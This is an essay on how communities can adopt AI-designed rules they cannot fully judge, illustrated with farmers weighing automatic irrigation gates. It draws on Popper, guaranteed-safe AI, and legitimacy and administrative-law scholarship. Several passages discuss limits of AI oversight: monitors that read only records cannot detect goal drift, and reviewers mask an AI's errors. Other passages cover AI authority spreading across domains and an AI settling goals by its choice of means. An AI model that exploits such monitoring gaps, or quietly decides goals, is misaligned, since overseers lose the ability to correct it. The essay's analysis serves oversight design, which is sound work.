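Farmers who can't tell good advice from bad can still limit the harm from bad advice. People often adopt things they don't understand because they can limit the harm in the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They could see within hours whether it had worked, and a patient who felt worse could stop taking it. But about eighty years passed before anyone linked aspirin to a rare and dangerous illness in children.

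A simple calculation shows how much it can help to limit the damage. Suppose that good gates would gain the farmers G and bad gates would cost them L, compared with keeping the present rules. If p is the chance that the gates are good, adopting them is worthwhile on average when

p > L / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 90, the farmers need to be more than 90 per cent sure that a gate is good. If they can remove bad gates early enough to cut the loss to 10, they need to be just over 50 per cent sure. They can then be wrong more often and still expect to gain, even though they are no better at judging gates.

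### Popper's case for small reforms

The philosopher Karl Popper recommended this approach to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted Utopian reformers, who draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuild everything to match it, with piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst existing evil and change one institution to reduce it. If a new unemployment insurance scheme fails, the damage is moderate and people can adjust the scheme. But when reformers change everything at once and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change was to blame.

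Popper also thought that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. This applies to the farmers, who can't describe a perfect system but know that the lowest farms ran dry last August. He added that a complete reconstruction takes so long that people's aims may change along the way, and that its leaders tend to silence complaints they could have learned from.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies similar thinking to rules for groups of AI agents. Nobody can design such rules once and assume they will work, so Törnberg follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in treating reforms as experiments. But Törnberg warns that rules that work well alone may have different effects together. This is a difficulty for Popper, because changing one thing at a time shows what each change does to the present system, but not what it will do after further changes.

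Some reforms also can't be made in small steps. A country can't move one driver in ten to the other side of the road. And if every small step has to be an improvement, the farmers can't reach a design that would make things worse partway through. That could rule out a shared reservoir, even if it would serve the basin best, because half a reservoir may be worse than none.

### What a pilot can miss

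A pilot tests the whole design on part of the population. Suppose the 1,000 farms form 20 districts, and five of them try the automatic gates for two years. Harvests rise, bills fall, and the farmers in those districts vote to keep the gates. Two kinds of harm could still appear later.

One problem takes time to develop. Each district has 60 people who know how to clear a blocked channel by hand, and it needs 35 of them after a bad flood. The gates ended the yearly work days where people learned to do this. Each year a tenth of those who know how leave or grow too old, and nobody replaces them. About 49 remain after two years, so the pilot looks fine. Just over 35 remain after five years, and 32 after six, which is too few to clear the channel.

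The other depends on how many districts have gates. The gates open when the soil becomes too dry, which happens everywhere on the same afternoon. A district with gates then draws 1 unit of water. A district under the old rules draws 0.4, because its farms take turns. With n automated districts, the total is

n + 0.4 × (20 − n) = 8 + 0.6n

The river can supply 12 units. The pilot uses 11, so nobody goes short. Seven automated districts would use 12.2, and all twenty would use 20, two-thirds more than the river can supply.

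The farmers can reduce the damage by adding districts gradually. The table shows how many districts would have gates when each harm appeared.

| Way of adopting the gates | When water first runs short | When a district first has too few people to clear a channel |
|---|---|---|
| All districts at once | 20 (year 1) | 20 (year 6) |
| Two-year pilot, then all the rest | 20 (year 3) | 20 (year 6) |
| Two-year pilot, then one more district a year | 7 (year 4) | 9 (year 6), or fewer if the farmers stop when water runs short |

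Gradual adoption also delays the benefits of a good design. Even if the gates are good, the last district will not get them until year 17, and its farmers may lose several harvests to drought in the meantime.

Studying the pilot's harvests and bills more closely would not have revealed either harm, because those records would look the same if neither harm were coming. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about software that monitors AI systems. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record can't help. The missing information has to come from outside the record. The farmers, for example, could count the people who can still clear a channel, or simulate a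 dry afternoon with gates in all twenty districts. Both checks are easy to do once somebody has thought of them.

A pilot can also make a design look better than it is, because people watch it closely and fix its faults. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls a similar effect masking. In one of the paper's examples, an AI gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the AI by the finished work overrates it by 35 per cent. Azevedo studies chains of AI systems and their reviewers, but engineers who free every jammed gate within the hour could hide a design's faults in the same way. The farmers should therefore count the jams as well as the floods, especially if they can't afford as many engineers per district across twenty districts.

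Li and colleagues also offer a rule for how far to go between checks. Suppose each new step goes right with a probability of at least p as long as the earlier steps did, and people want at least a probability τ that every step since the last check is sound. They can then take at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 95 per cent and τ is 50 per cent, they can take 13 steps. If the farmers treat each new district as a step and want τ to be 90 per cent, they should stop and check after every two districts. To use the rule they have to know p, which is hard to estimate for a new institution. They also need checks that can detect what has gone wrong, and no inspection for blocked channels in year two will find a harm that begins in year six.

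### Rules that end unless people renew them

The farmers could give the rules an expiry date. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses an early example, the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, but only for six months and only to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, the best-known of these dictators, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and resigned at once. Modern emergency powers have often lasted longer and spread further than their purpose required. Rost cites the view that this is partly a design fault, because the arrangements for returning power are weaker than those for granting it.

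An expiry date and a right of repeal produce different results when people are divided or don't care. Suppose a decision needs the votes of more than half of all farmers, and 40 per cent vote to keep the gates, 35 per cent vote to remove them and 25 per cent don't vote. Neither side has a majority, so the gates stay under a right of repeal but go under an expiry date. An expiry date therefore makes the gates' supporters responsible for showing that the gates work.

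The farmers also have to choose the right date to review the rules. If the rules expire in year five, the farmers will probably renew them a year before the first district runs out of people who can clear a channel. If they vote every four years, their first vote after that shortage appears will be in year eight.

A vote to go back is useful only if going back is still possible. Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious, irreversible step. For the farmers, that could mean leaving the hand-operated gates in place beside the automatic ones and continuing the work days. This would take time and money every year. But if each district trained six people a year, it would keep all 60, which would also prevent the harm in year six.

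Making a system easy to change can also be dangerous. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an article about the US government's cost-cutting office, warns that if AI ran a welfare programme, a single change to its instructions could redirect benefits from one group to another. The farmers need to make it easy to return to the old rules without making it easy for whoever runs the computer to change who gets water.

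Gradual adoption can also produce an outcome that people never decided on. Rost describes legislatures that see a capable AI authority do well in one area and hand it another, with a proper vote each time, until they have little left to decide. A crisis can speed this up, because people tend to approve an intervention afterwards if it worked. The farmers could approve the gates district by district without ever voting on whether they want a basin without meetings. They could guard against this by requiring a separate vote on the whole scheme before it extends beyond, say, ten districts.

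### A certificate for the gates

A mathematical proof could cover year six without anyone having to wait for it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that AI systems should come with such proofs. Their framework has three parts:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what people are uncertain about.
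- **The safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate may be about a probability, such as the chance that a channel will overflow being at most one in a thousand in any year. People don't have to understand how the AI chooses its actions, just as they don't need to follow a long proof once a proof checker has accepted it.

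All three parts look feasible for the machinery of the gates. Engineers know how water moves through a canal, and they can put limits on how fast the river could rise. The specification could require that the gates never draw more than 12 units in total. A certificate would then rule out the shortage that the pilot missed, whatever the farmers did, as long as they couldn't override the gates.

The rules as an institution are much harder to certify. The world model would have to predict when neighbours stop helping one another, and nobody has equations for that. The specification would have to define cooperation, which the farmers haven't mentioned. A proof can still cover parts of an institution that don't depend on predicting people, such as a limit on how much water any farm can take. But farmers might take a certificate for those parts as proof that the whole scheme is safe.

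Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether that system will keep to a fixed goal forever. They accept that people can ask for a weaker guarantee, such as one that covers a limited period and that they renew before it expires.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to build tools of this kind and try them on systems such as power grids. Engineers already have good physical models of power grids, so success there would not show that anyone could certify a constitution. In 2026, Li and colleagues still asked designers what evidence shows that the specification matches what people authorised, and that the model matches the conditions in which the system will run.

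### Choosing among competing plans

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people could divide planning and action among several AI systems instead of building a single agent that does both. Some systems could propose plans, others could criticise and compare them, and people could choose one. Further systems would then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps while others watched the results. A system that only proposes plans needs no lasting goals of its own, because its job ends once it has made a proposal.

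This could help the farmers even if none of them can judge a plan on its own. If one plan installs automatic gates and another keeps the yearly meeting, the difference draws their attention to the meeting, and they may realise that they care about it.

Comparing the plans helps only if they differ on the point that matters. Systems trained on similar data could all propose automatic gates and differ only on which manufacturer to use. The farmers could ask for plans that differ as much as possible, but the systems would still decide which differences count.

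Choosing among only a few plans also protects the farmers less than it seems to from overrating the winner. If three systems each search ten thousand plans for the one the farmers will like most, most of the selection happens before the farmers see any plans.

### Rules for people who did not choose them

A farmer who buys an unfamiliar new pump takes the risk herself, but water rules also bind farmers who voted against them and children who had no vote. Those people can reasonably ask why they should obey, and it isn't enough to answer that the rules will probably work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, lists damage to legitimacy among the risks of delegation, along with people's inability to understand an AI's decisions or tell whether those decisions serve the user's interests.

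Rost starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Its defenders must therefore give reasons that citizens can understand and assess, which Rawls called public reason. The philosopher David Estlund adds that knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. An engineer may understand the canal better than all 1,000 farmers and still have no authority over their fields.

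Rost then examines an extreme case in which an AI far more capable than any human institution governs one limited area, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. People can override the AI, must renew its authority periodically, and control everything else. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Even so, the arrangement fails four of six tests for reasons that would apply however people built it.

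| Test | What it requires | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and solving it needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest decisions effectively, so the AI has no power to interfere as it likes | Fails, and solving it needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI handles only what lower levels of government cannot, and its powers do not spread | Fails, but better institutions might solve it |
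| Resilience | Government still works if the AI breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might solve it |
| Accountability | The AI's reasons are open, it answers to somebody, and failure has consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. With a superintelligent AI, all three checks would fail together if people could no longer judge its work, because they would need that ability to understand its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

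Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges use a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, provided the judges were warned about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. Better tools or laws could expose such reasoning. Only incomprehensible reasoning creates the deeper problem, and Rost expects it from a superintelligence because its advantage would come from thinking in ways people can't.

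One objection is that tests taken from democratic theory are bound to fail an AI that by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't reject everything. But those institutions are made up of humans, so the mixed results don't show that any superintelligent authority could pass. Rost concedes that a more permissive theory might let people judge an authority by its results. Citizens would then need to know what would have happened without that authority, and an AI much cleverer than they are could influence the measures they used.

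The farmers are better placed in one respect. If an AI designs rules and then stops, it doesn't govern anyone, and the farmers can read its rules even if they can't follow the search that produced them. Suppose a rule bars farms from keeping their gates open for more than six hours while the river is below a certain mark. Any farmer can check whether her neighbour obeys it, argue that the rule is unfair, and propose eight hours instead. She can't do any of this with a neural network that sets every gate minute by minute. The farmers could therefore insist on rules that fit on a few pages, much as DeepMind's researchers kept their AI's sharing rule simple enough to describe in words. The farmers might lose some harvest by doing so.

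### Easier scrutiny or better excuses?

Governments already make rules that few people can understand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Courts can check that an agency gave reasons, but they often can't tell whether the reasons were good. During one technical dispute, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

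Caputo hopes that AI can make such decisions easier to understand. A farmer could ask why a rule cuts her water and get an answer that cites the page of the official record. A judge could ask which assumption the conclusion depends on. Agencies would have to record each AI system's purpose, tests and versions so that people could inspect it. If a change to a system amounted to changing the rule, the agency would have to repeat the rule-making process. These requirements would also make it harder to redirect a welfare programme by quietly changing an AI's instructions.

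Caputo is most optimistic about routine decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, because the criteria are already fairly clear. The greatest risk is in decisions that trade one value against another. Presenting an AI's answer as settling such a trade-off may cause "values laundering", in which a choice about values is mistaken for a neutral calculation.

For example, suppose plan A raises the upstream farms' harvest by 30 tonnes and lowers the downstream farms' harvest by 20, while plan B raises each by 4. An AI that maximises total harvest picks A, because A adds 10 tonnes overall and B adds 8. But if a tonne for the poorer downstream farms counts one and a half times as much as a tonne upstream, A scores 0 and B scores 10. An official who announces that the AI found plan A optimal hides the decision to count every tonne equally.

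*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* argues that the moral problem with some algorithmic systems lies both in the values built into them and in the way wrongs become mixed up with acceptable processes. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI must dissolve responsibility in this way. When it does, they blame the choices people made in designing the technology and the institution. The farmers could therefore require a named official to publish and publicly defend the weights.

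The economist James Broughel doubts that easier reading will change much. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) replies to a shorter essay in which Caputo expressed the same hope. Broughel argues that agencies mostly shape their decisions outside the public process, so the reasons they publish may not be the ones they acted on. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may only help them write better-looking justifications.

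AI could even weaken public comment, one of the better parts of the process. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all reported that public comments had led to some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take knowledge and money to write, which suggested that the sender had something at stake. Once anyone can produce one with little of either, officials may discount them all, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. An official investigation found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 US internet rule were fabricated, even before AI made plausible comments so easy to produce.

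Caputo answered that legislators, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies directly, but accepted that legal reforms are probably necessary too. An AI could notice that an agency's stated reason conflicts with its own data, but it would have much more trouble finding a reason that nobody wrote down. Broughel wants agencies to answer for outcomes, which would avoid this problem wherever people can measure outcomes in time. The farmers could dismiss a water manager if the lowest farms ran dry in August, but the manager might have retired before they noticed that neighbours no longer helped one another.

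### People set the goals, AI chooses the means

Several works from 2026 propose protecting legitimacy by dividing responsibilities between people and AI. Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goals of an AI that serves them, even if machines do all the routine work and checking. The AI may analyse goals and advise on them, but it has no authority to adopt them. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the people in charge have chosen an acceptable goal.

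Törnberg also requires that the people who set the goals answer to those affected. In this plan for AI-run science, people would decide which problems deserve resources and which risks are acceptable, and AI agents would choose how to investigate. Törnberg notes that a narrow goal can distort the result, so people must be able to revise the goal and leave room for discoveries nobody asked for.

The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni makes a similar distinction for lawmaking in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He argues that AI may help legislatures gather, compare and explain information, but that democratic institutions should still balance competing interests, justify their choices and take responsibility for them. One reason he gives is that AI's knowledge depends on the past, while legislation creates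 something for the future.

The division works well when the means have few side effects. If the farmers want a pump that lifts a certain amount of water using the least electricity, they can let the AI choose the shape of the blades. The division works badly for institutions, because choosing the means often settles the goal. Suppose the farmers' goal is that the lowest farms must have water in August. Automatic gates would achieve this, and so would a timetable that neighbours agree at a yearly meeting. If the AI chooses the gates, it also decides that the basin will do without the meeting. It can do this without overruling the farmers, because they never stated a goal about the meeting.

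Providing information can have the same effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot summarising a policy area for an official already decides what to include and leave out. This would count as help with knowledge under Zamboni's division. But if forty plans would supply the lowest farms and the AI presents only the four cheapest, the farmers may never learn that a plan with a meeting was possible.

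The means can also change the goals people set later, since the farmers who revise those goals in thirty years will have grown up with the gates.

It would be better to let people decide whenever two plans meet the stated goal about equally well but differ in ways they might care about. The farmers could ask the AI to list these differences and a second system to look for any it missed, although the list might still be incomplete.

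People also need time and information to use this power well. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. They warn that people checking an AI's work sometimes miss its errors and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. If the farmers approve a list of forty differences at the end of a long meeting, the AI may in practice have chosen the goal that they formally set.
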